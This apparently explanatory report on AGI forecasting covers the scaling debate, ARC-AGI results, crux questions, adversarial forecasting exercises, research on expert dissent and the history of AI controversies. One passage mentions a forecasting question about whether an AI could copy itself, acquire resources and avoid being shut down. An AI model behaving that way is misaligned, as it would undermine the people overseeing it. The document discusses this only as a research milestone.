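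GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. By the measure that matters most to Chollet, it learned these games faster than people do, so training and spending don't fully explain its results. It still had vastly more training than any human player, and one run through the test cost about $19,000. Chollet had already said in 2025, after the first reasoning models came out, that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to five.

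Chollet's preferred design also works. The Decoder describes it as a neural network that suggests promising building blocks and a symbolic search that assembles them into a program for each problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top ARC-AGI-2 score of 24% in ARC Prize's yearly competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware. This year the top score was 91%, and Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test for much of the progress. Such ideas therefore seem to help small systems a lot, but large systems have reached the same scores by other methods.

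ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones. The designers look for tasks that current AI fails, so the first scores will probably be low whether or not AI is missing some ability, and they will be very weak evidence that it is. How long the test remains unsolved will be better evidence. If the best models still score below 30% after three years of further scaling, Chollet will have found a real gap.

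### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, doesn't fully agree with either camp. Optimists often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. But in a September 2025 interview he called language models a dead end. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal that makes one outcome better than another. They also stop learning when training ends, so a deployed model's parameters stay the same, whereas a new employee improves over six months.

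Reinforcement learning has weakened the complaint about goals, since a model that attempts a million problems and learns from the results is learning from experience in roughly Sutton's sense. The complaint that models don't learn after release still holds for most models. Developers work around this with notes, long contexts and frequent new versions. On ARC-AGI-3, one workaround, preserving earlier reasoning, raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% without changing its parameters. It is fair for skeptics to say that this proves how much retained experience matters, and for optimists to reply that ordinary software supplied it.

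A job lasts for years, though, far longer than a game, and nobody has shown that notes and summaries can replace what an accountant absorbs about one company's clients over a year. An agent's learning curve on the job would test this. If the agent starts out brilliant but is no better in its third month, that would support Sutton. The two sides should also agree in advance on what it would mean if a laboratory got its models to update their own parameters every night, because Sutton could call it the missing ingredient and his opponents could call it an incremental improvement.

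### Data, power and money

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. A shortage of text, power or money would change the dates in a forecast but not the probability of a missing ingredient.

If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI's recent figures for new capacity suggest, a hundredfold increase takes about five years. At 1.5-fold a year, it takes more than eleven. Under the 2020 scaling law, a hundredfold increase cuts a model's loss by about a fifth. A forecaster who thinks AGI is two such increases away would put it about ten years off at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. Better algorithms, which this calculation leaves out, would shorten both times.

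The shortage of text matters less than it did, because reinforcement learning generates new data from a model's attempts at problems. This works best where a program can check the attempts, so a shortage of good feedback may replace the shortage of good data. Growth in capacity is easy to track from year to year. If annual growth fell below 1.5-fold and stayed there for two years, that would be strong evidence for the pessimists about resources, but almost none for LeCun's view.

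### The case for scaling

Optimists also argue from the record of scaling so far. Without a change of paradigm, models have overcome limits in long reasoning, unfamiliar puzzles and exploration without instructions, which critics had attributed to the models' design. If nobody can name a cognitive task on which scaling has stopped helping, the simplest guess is that it will keep helping. Optimists add that AI now does a growing share of AI research, so it may help find any missing ingredient.

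The argument has a serious weakness, which is that training needs a signal of success, and that signal is easy to get in mathematics, code and games but not in most other work. Some of the resulting ability has spread to work such as strategy, management or the choice of research questions, as one might expect. But the low marks that METR's staff gave to AI-designed tests, and the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work, suggest that it spreads slowly.

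At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it wasn't unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) replies that the evidence doesn't yet show robust ability across real life, open-ended invention, or superiority at most economically valuable work. Brockman's claim is no more testable than LeCun's "dead end", so optimists should also have to say what evidence would change their minds. Such evidence could be a year or more in which computation keeps growing but time horizons stop doubling, or two generations of models that improve at mathematics but not at work that only experts can judge.

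### From an argument to a question

The skeptics' strong claims about long reasoning and unfamiliar puzzles have been tested and have failed. Their claims about household robotics, learning on the job, robustness and invention are still open. A forecaster can turn each open dispute into a question with a date, a threshold and a judge. The table gives examples, all for the end of 2028. The thresholds are invented, and the two camps would need to negotiate them.

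| Dispute | Question | "Yes" would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world | Will a robot controlled by a network derived from a language model clear the table, load the dishwasher and wipe the counters without help in 18 of 20 homes that are new to it? | LeCun |
| Learning on the job | Will an agent that starts at a new hire's level in ten offices match the typical human hire after three months, with no retraining by its developer? | Sutton |
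| Work no program can check | Will senior scientists who don't know which is which prefer AI research plans to those of experienced colleagues in at least half of 200 comparisons? | Marcus |
| Continued progress | Will the longest 50% time horizon grow by less than half during 2028? | Optimists |

A good question isn't necessarily a crux. To find out, a forecaster asks people from each camp for three numbers, which are the probability of a "yes" and the probability of AGI given each answer. Suppose that an optimist gives the question about learning on the job a 60% chance of a "yes", and AGI by 2035 a 75% chance after a "yes" and 37.5% after a "no". A skeptic gives 20%, 34% and 4%. The three numbers determine each person's overall forecast:

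$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.60$$

$$0.2 \times 0.34 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.10$$

If someone's stated forecast doesn't match this sum, they need to revise one of their numbers, and that alone often makes the exercise worthwhile. The two forecasts are now 50 points apart. A "yes" would narrow the gap to 41 points and a "no" to about 34, so this question is a crux for both forecasters, although neither answer would bring them to agreement. A question that changed neither forecast would be useless here.

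### What happened when forecasters tried this

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It was about the risk from AI, not scaling. The 22 participants included a concerned group, all specialists, who gave AI a median 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, who gave it 0.12%. Over eight weeks they discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

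Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few good questions will settle a deep disagreement, although a catastrophe in 2100 is far removed from anything observable by 2030. Part of the disagreement was about timing, since the groups were much closer on a vaguer and more distant question. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

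METR and the institute chose a nearer target for a pilot study in 2025. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up at least threefold. They measured progress by growth in "effective compute", which combines added computation with better algorithms. Improvements in algorithms are converted into computation by estimating how much more of it the older algorithms would need to match a newer model. Progress would meet the threshold if effective compute grew by as large a factor in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Participants estimated the probability of this, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached various milestones.

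| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

When participants assumed that AI would succeed on month-long projects, the gap between the two groups fell from 12 points to 2.5. The groups mostly agreed about what would follow from that ability, but disagreed about whether AI would have it in time. RE-Bench is a set of research tasks that take about a day. Assuming success on it made little difference to either group because many participants already expected it, and even a difficult milestone can't distinguish the groups' views if both expect it.

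The superforecasters accounted for nearly all of the change. The experts' median hardly moved, so the milestone was a crux for the superforecasters but seemingly not for the experts, though medians from eight people are too rough to support strong conclusions. Assuming that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers left the groups further apart. Under that assumption, the experts thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very doubtful.

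The experts and superforecasters didn't converge at all on the consequences for society. The pilot also covered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. METR found from the written explanations that experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what the question meant, even after several organisations had worked on the wording.

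METR describes the results as only suggestive because the sample was tiny and unrepresentative and some answers differed by orders of magnitude. Nobody has yet run the same exercise with architectural skeptics such as LeCun and Sutton on one side and AI lab researchers on the other. The pilot suggests that such an exercise should ask about AGI or something nearer, not the fate of civilization, and use milestones hard enough that the two sides disagree about whether AI will reach them.

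## Setting a starting weight: how often dissenting experts prove right

Until questions like these are resolved, a forecaster has to give each camp some starting weight. The record of expert minorities in other fields doesn't supply a single rate at which dissenters turn out to be right. *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* (Lee and Lee, 2017) compared the size of majorities with their accuracy in nine domains and found that the relationship varied greatly between domains. If 80% of experts agree, the chance that they are right could be well above or below 80%. The research is more useful for deciding which dissenters to take seriously.

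### Extreme forecasts and bold ones

The best-known warning about dissenters is *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010), which found that economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes more often had larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. The study used forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal, and counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) adds that the analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

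Another of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, correctly forecast high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before this success, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. In the next period, he ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation, according to Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*.

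In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang's explanation is that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. Suppose a crash happens in 10 quarters out of 200. A careful forecaster predicts a crash in 30% of those 10 quarters and 1% of the others, for three hits and about two false alarms. A reckless forecaster predicts one in 60% of the crash quarters and 40% of the others, for six hits and 76 false alarms. Counting only hits favors the reckless forecaster, even though that forecaster is wrong in 80 quarters and the careful one in about nine.

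Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that scoring people only on extreme outcomes is bound to discredit skillful forecasters when events are hard to predict. On his blog, the economist Cochrane (2014) quotes an article with a political example, in which experts who foresaw the breakup of Yugoslavia also wrongly expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania.

Denrell and Fang's sample covered only three years of quarterly forecasts, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, and that is too short to include many separate surprises. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it applies as much to people who predicted early that scaling would succeed as to skeptics who may be proved right later.

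Stock analysts seem to show the opposite. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) sorted forecasts of company earnings into bold and herding ones and found that the bold ones were more accurate on average. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a large brokerage and followed few industries.

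### How the two findings fit together

The studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Clement and Tse counted a forecast as bold if it moved away from both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, even by a cent. Denrell and Fang studied people who had correctly predicted outcomes far from the consensus. Analysts may depart from the consensus because they have good information or because they trust bad information too much, and overconfident people tend to move further from it.

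A model in Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, makes this precise. Let c be the consensus, y the forecast that an analyst's private information alone would suggest, and k the weight the analyst gives it. The published forecast is

$$f = k\,y + (1-k)\,c$$

Suppose the consensus has an average squared error of 1, and errors in private information are unrelated to errors in the consensus. One analyst has private information as accurate as the consensus. Her best weight for that information is 0.5, which cuts her average squared error to 0.5. A colleague's information has an average squared error of 9, so he should give it a weight of only 0.1. If he gives it 0.3 instead, his average squared error is 1.3, and he would have done better to repeat the consensus. Yet he looks bolder than she does, because his average squared distance from the consensus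 is 0.9 and hers is 0.5.

Chen and Jiang tested this on 1.37 million earnings forecasts made between 1985 and 2001. More able analysts stood somewhat further from the consensus, though the correlation was only 0.18. Among analysts with similar track records, the less able ones overweighted their private information more. On average, about 19% of a forecast's distance from the consensus was error, so most of the typical dissent was justified.

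That average hides a large difference between good news and bad. When analysts were more optimistic than the consensus, about 75% of the distance was error. When they were more pessimistic, they hadn't gone far enough, and should have moved about 14% further. Chen and Jiang attribute much of this to incentives, since favorable forecasts please the companies that analysts cover and whose banking business their employers want. A forecaster could reasonably carry this over to AI by discounting dissent more when it points in the direction that pays the dissenter. (The same goes for a majority.)

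Michel and Pandes (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Revisions and Overconfidence*, ranked forecasts by distance from the previous month's consensus. The most extreme fifth had an average error of 5.94% of the share price, compared with 1.05% for the fifth closest to the consensus. Some of the gap arose because extreme forecasts were more common for small companies with unpredictable earnings, but extreme forecasts still did worse after adjustments for size and several other differences. The results were mixed for companies that were easy to forecast. Of the analysts whose forecasts were most extreme in one year, 47% were in the same group the next year, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

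Applying any of these percentages to AGI would be a mistake. Earnings analysts learn every quarter whether they were right. *Are Accurate Bold Forecasts Better than Accurate Non-Bold Forecasts* (Zhou, 2013) reviews research showing that analysts who make inaccurate bold forecasts lose credibility and sometimes their jobs, so they have a reason to stay near the consensus unless they know something others don't. An AI expert who gives a date for AGI far from the consensus may not find out for decades whether it was right, and may get plenty of invitations to speak in the meantime.

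### Small groups of good forecasters

Someone who distrusts the crowd could follow the one dissenter with the best record. Mannes and colleagues compared this strategy with averaging everyone and with averaging a few people who had been accurate in the past. They used about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies, of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts by economists of six US indicators between 1969 and 2009. The average of three to six people consistently beat the person with the best record, and did at least as well as the average of the whole crowd. The published version, from 2014, added simulations, covered 90 data sets and recommended groups of five. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* reports a similar result from fantasy soccer, where researchers could pick the better group in advance.

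Averaging works because people err in opposite directions. If inflation turns out to be 3%, forecasts of 1% and 4% miss by two points and one point, while their average misses by half a point. Averaging three to five people's forecasts provides most of this benefit. Choosing a small group is also easier than finding the single best forecaster, because the group only needs to include some of the better ones.

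For the scaling dispute, experts' past accuracy has to be measured on questions that resolve sooner than the date of AGI, and a later section uses such records to set weights. A small group can also contain no one from the minority. If 20% of experts are architectural skeptics, and skill is unrelated to which side an expert takes, a group of five will contain no skeptic about 33% of the time. The group's average may still be accurate over many questions, but on this one it could leave out the hypothesis the forecaster most needs to consider.

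### Why famous dissenters can't give a base rate

Defenders of a minority view often cite Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents move and whom most geologists didn't believe until the 1960s. They also cite Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who argued in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, when doctors blamed stress and acid. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

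People remember these cases because the dissenters won. Calculating a base rate also requires counting the comparable dissents that failed. If five serious dissents failed for every one that succeeded, the rate is 17%, but if 500 failed, it is 0.2%. Nobody has the full list, and some failed dissenters were respected experts. Peter Duesberg was a distinguished virologist when he began to argue in 1987 that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. A usable count would have to start from dissents written down before anyone knew the answer, as the studies of economists and stock analysts do.

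"Proved right" is also hard to define. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about what moves them, and geologists had good reason to say the forces he proposed were far too weak. A scaling skeptic could similarly be right that AGI needs a new ingredient but wrong about what it is.

The stories do show that a correct minority can wait a long time for acceptance. Cotra (2026) notes in *Science and speculation* that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. She argues that science is slow by design, because it admits only evidence strong enough to persuade people who start from different beliefs. If so, the lack of a consensus is weak evidence against a claim that is new or hard to test. But this applies as much to an optimist's claim that AGI will arrive in 2029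 as to a skeptic's claim that the whole field has taken a wrong turn.

### The dissent on Iraq's nuclear program

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. Most judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's small Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) recorded its dissent in the estimate. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the program had ended in 1991 and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

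Much of the majority's case rested on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which the CIA believed were for uranium centrifuges. INR agreed with centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy that the tubes were poorly suited to that use, and thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The department shared the doubts about the tubes but agreed with the majority about the program on other grounds. INR also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

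The dissent was informative because INR had seen the majority's evidence, named the inferences it rejected, and drew on people who knew more about centrifuges than most of the majority did. INR was also careful not to claim too much. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and thought Iraq might be making a limited effort to get them, but said the evidence didn't show a full program. It declined to guess when Iraq might have a bomb.

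All of this was visible in 2002, so a reader could have given the dissent extra weight without knowing the outcome. However, INR wrongly agreed with the other agencies that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. This is also a single case, chosen partly because the dissenters were right, so it can illustrate what informed dissent looks like but not how often it succeeds.

### How many separate opinions there are

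The same estimate shows that agreement can be weak evidence when everyone relies on the same source. The agencies agreed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but the claim came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

Statistics gives a way to express this. Suppose that n judges each estimate a quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

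$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

With m fully independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would be as accurate as the actual group:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With the AAAI survey's 475 respondents and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the result is 475/143.2, or about 3.3. Adding more people hardly raises it, since it can never exceed 1/ρ.

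| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 80 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 475 | 475 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

In the earlier example with 80 optimists and 20 skeptics, a correlation of 0.3 within each camp makes the optimists worth 3.2 independent opinions and the skeptics 3.0. Weighting the camps in proportion to those numbers gives the skeptics 48%. Their weight would rise to 64% if the optimists' correlation were 0.6 because they all relied on the same few charts, and fall to 33% if instead the skeptics' correlation were 0.6 because they were all repeating LeCun.

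These figures assume that the judges are equally accurate, that their estimates are averaged with equal weight, and that their errors aren't all biased in the same direction, because averaging can't remove a shared bias. The formula also applies to numerical estimates, so it is only an analogy for AAAI's respondents, who chose between degrees of likelihood. Comparing the camps also requires that one camp's errors be unrelated to the other's. People are assigned to a camp by their answer, so agreement within a camp doesn't prove that its members copied anyone.

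Large errors can also make an average of forecasts unreliable. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examined more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts and found far more extreme errors than a normal distribution would produce. In Cooke's (2026) simulations in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, such outliers sometimes kept an average from stabilizing, however many forecasts it included. The effective number then makes the average look more reliable than it is. Using the median would reduce the influence of these outliers.

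The value of 0.3 is also an assumption. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors about AGI before the answer is known. In some fields, the correlation between experts' errors is much higher. According to *Experts' earning forecasts*, which covers 1987 to 2004, stock analysts' forecasts were five to ten times closer to one another than to the earnings companies later reported. If their typical error is five times the typical spread among them, ρ is about 0.96, and any number of analysts counts as roughly one independent analyst. An unexpected recession would make them all wrong together, even if none had copied another.

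So the number of experts who hold a view is a weak guide to how much weight it should get. If 20% of experts dissent, a starting weight anywhere from 20% to 50% seems defensible, with the higher end for a minority whose evidence is clearly separate from the majority's.

### When disagreement supports a consensus

In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018), the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that disagreement among experts can be a reason to trust them on what they agree on. If experts argue openly about many questions, they evidently form their own opinions and feel free to express them. When they do agree, shared evidence is a better explanation than conformity.

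Suppose ten experts answer a yes-or-no question on which either answer was equally likely beforehand. If they think independently, each has a 70% chance of being right. If they conform, they all give the same answer, which has a 50% chance of being right. An outsider who thinks conformity is as likely as independence should put the chance that a unanimous panel is right at only 51%. If the outsider then learns that these experts disagree vigorously about other questions, and becomes 99% sure that they are independent, the chance rises to 87%.

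Dissent on the question itself can have an even larger effect in this model. If the panel splits eight to two, the experts can't all have conformed, and the chance that the majority is right is above 99%. An eight-to-two split is therefore much better evidence here than a unanimous vote. This result depends on the assumption that if two experts thought for themselves, the other eight did too. If the eight all copied one colleague, the panel contains one independent opinion against two, and the majority has a 30% chance of being right.

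Dellsén's argument therefore holds if the disagreement is among the people whose agreement is in question. It gives some support to claims that both scaling optimists and architectural skeptics accept, such as that machines can in principle reach human-level intelligence, but little to the optimists' belief that the present approach is enough. Most prominent skeptics work outside the leading laboratories, so their freedom to object doesn't show that laboratory employees have reached their own conclusions. Open disagreement among those employees would be better evidence that they have.

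### Signs that dissent is informed

A forecaster can use four signs to choose a minority's starting weight within the range. The forecaster should check the majority for the same signs, since it can be badly informed too. No sign is enough by itself. Sohn, for example, had separate evidence from a jeans maker and made a specific prediction, but his record was poor.

1. Do the dissenters have evidence that the majority lacks? Experiments on the disputed ability count for more than another reading of the same benchmark results. If twenty people cite one experiment, it is still one experiment.
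2. Have they made predictions specific enough to fail? As with the test questions in the previous section, a useful prediction has a date and a threshold, and the majority expects a different result.
3. Do they know the majority's case? They should be able to describe it in terms its supporters would accept, and name the step they reject, as INR did with the tubes. A skeptic who hasn't tried a recent model fails this test, and so does an optimist who thinks skeptics deny that AI has improved.
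4. How have they done on other questions? The record has to include their misses and cover enough separate questions that one lucky call can't dominate it. Someone who disagrees with the consensus on nearly everything deserves less weight than someone who usually accepts it and objects here.

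## Setting a starting weight: what past disputes in AI show

AI researchers have argued since the 1950s about which approach would produce intelligent machines, and several times a minority has claimed that the dominant approach lacked something essential. These disputes resemble the one about scaling much more closely than inflation forecasts do.

The majority's record began badly. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend a summer at Dartmouth College working out how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems, but this forecast was wildly wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that it would have looked like the most reliable forecast of its day,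 since it came from the people best qualified to make one.

### The perceptron controversy

Two schools soon formed. Symbolic AI tried to write down knowledge as explicit rules, while the other school simulated networks of neurons. According to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the first took problem solving as its model of intelligence and the second took learning.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, led the second school with a machine called the perceptron. Each detector unit took input from part of an image. An output unit multiplied the detectors' signals by adjustable weights, added the results, and fired if the total passed a threshold. Training changed the weights when the output was wrong. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy, which funded the work, expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

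By the late 1960s, believers in neural networks were a minority. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that a network with one layer of adjustable weights can't do certain simple tasks. The simplest is "exclusive or", in which the output should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, this requires

$$w_1 > \theta,\qquad w_2 > \theta,\qquad 0 \le \theta,\qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

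The first two conditions make the sum of the weights greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work. One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output's total. If the other weights are 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, the output fires when one input is on but not when both are.

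Minsky and Papert also proved more general results. To tell whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even, at least one detector has to cover the whole image. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the detectors have to cover more points as the image grows. But they had no proof about networks with several adjustable layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

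The AI field nevertheless came to treat the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority. His thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), gives the details and draws on interviews with many of the participants. Neural network researchers already knew the limits of a single layer, which they saw as a first step. Their main problem was that nobody knew how to train several layers, and two of the three main groups had given up on neural networks before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group had moved into signal processing, and the Stanford Research Institute's to a robot based on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt carried on with little money until he died in 1971.

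Most of the researchers had already left the field when the "sterile" remark was made, so O'Toole (2026) overstates its influence in *Quote Origin* by calling it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. Olazaran may overstate the social causes, which he was bound to find because he starts from the principle that evidence alone never closes a scientific controversy. But Marshall Yovits, who had managed the Navy's funding, told him that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

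In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly. This settled the narrow question of whether multilayer networks could learn, 17 years after Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. According to The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, Papert later conceded that neural networks had become the new favorite.

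### Dreyfus against symbolic AI

Meanwhile, the symbolic majority had its own critic in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom the research organization RAND recruited through his brother to evaluate its AI program (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that people rely on abilities that symbolic programs lacked, namely noticing things at the edge of attention, separating the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought programmers could handle only two. The others would require "computers of an entirely different sort".

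AI researchers were furious, and Papert wrote a long essay, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, to show that Dreyfus's errors were "not occasional". But Dreyfus was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade. Herbert Simon, a leader of the RAND program, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with being right for the right reasons, for instance about why computers would struggle with ambiguous language. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for a charitable funder, expected to dislike Dreyfus's report but came away impressed. He found that AI researchers had hardly answered it, and had often misrepresented it when they did.

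Dreyfus took his conclusion too far. He suggested that AI was close to its limit and that researchers would eventually have to think about non-digital machines, but today's neural networks run on digital chips. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running symbolic programs. Dreyfus was right about what AI lacked if we accept this generous reading, but if he meant the term literally, he was right about the problem and wrong about the solution.

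He wasn't quite alone. Shannon, one of the four organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer in which groups of components shared each function, which is a fair description of a neural network. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly thought it would take longer.

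### Lighthill and the expert systems boom

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the government's science funding council. He thought well of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but not of connecting them by building general-purpose robots. He argued that methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

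Lighthill was in the minority among AI researchers, but the people who set the budgets agreed with him. The combinatorial explosion he described was real, and general-purpose household robots are still unreliable 53 years later. But he was wrong to expect little from general methods. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players by using neural networks to choose which moves to search.

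Money returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. One configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers warned that expectations were too high and could end in an "AI winter". The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987, so the researchers were right about the decline and its timing.

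This success is only weak evidence about forecasts of AGI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was about useful narrow programs. The search for old forecasts that he drew on found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The skeptics may also have been a majority of experienced researchers, and a minority only if investors and new companies are included.

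### Statistics against hand-written rules

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, argued against McCarthy's and Minsky's optimism at a public debate in 1961. A committee he chaired reported in 1966 that machines couldn't translate general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Pierce was equally scathing about speech recognition. He was right about the methods of the time, but a small group at IBM soon tried a different approach.

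From 1972 Frederick Jelinek's group treated speech recognition as a problem of probability, while most specialists favored hand-written rules about sounds and grammar. In 1988 the group applied the same idea to translation. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that maximizes the product of two probabilities:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e\; P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English, and P(f | e) is the probability that f would be its French translation. The program estimated both from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. The first factor is a language model, a distant ancestor of today's. One reviewer of the 1988 paper objected that the crude force of computers wasn't science.

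Statistical methods dominated speech recognition by the late 1980s, about 15 years after Jelinek's group began. Translation took longer. Google didn't replace its rule-based system with a statistical one until 2006 and 2007, and neural networks began replacing that in 2016. The statistical side kept much of its opponents' work. Speech recognizers used hand-written pronunciation dictionaries, and many later translation systems used grammar again.

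### Neural networks before 2012

The revival that backpropagation started didn't last. By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, which had cleaner mathematics and often did better on the small data sets then available. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among the few who kept working on neural networks. They expected networks with many layers to learn useful features that engineers otherwise had to design.

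LeCun had shown in 1989 that a network could read handwritten digits, and banks used his later systems to process checks. But the dispute lasted until the ImageNet competition of 2012, in which programs had to identify objects in photographs after training on 1.2 million examples. Each program had five guesses per photograph. A network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton got all five wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

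The core of the winning method was more than twenty years old. By the time it won, there was more data, graphics chips were faster, and researchers had added a handful of training techniques. The majority in 2000 may therefore have been right about what worked then, but their view was a poor basis for forecasting what would work in 2015.

### The early believers in scaling

Around 2018 most language researchers thought that bigger networks would write more fluently but that understanding and reasoning would require new ideas. A minority, many of them at OpenAI, predicted that the same basic design would gain broad abilities if developers simply made it larger. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published power laws that quantified part of this claim. That May OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor and could pick up many tasks from a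 few examples in its prompt.

Other researchers were slow to notice, partly because they were reading about old models. For *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the limits of language models from a 2021 conference and found that none examined a model newer than the summer of 2019. The age of the models mattered because on one test of common sense, the 2018 model BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a nearly identical design scored 96%. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, progress in 2022 and 2023 still surprised most experts.

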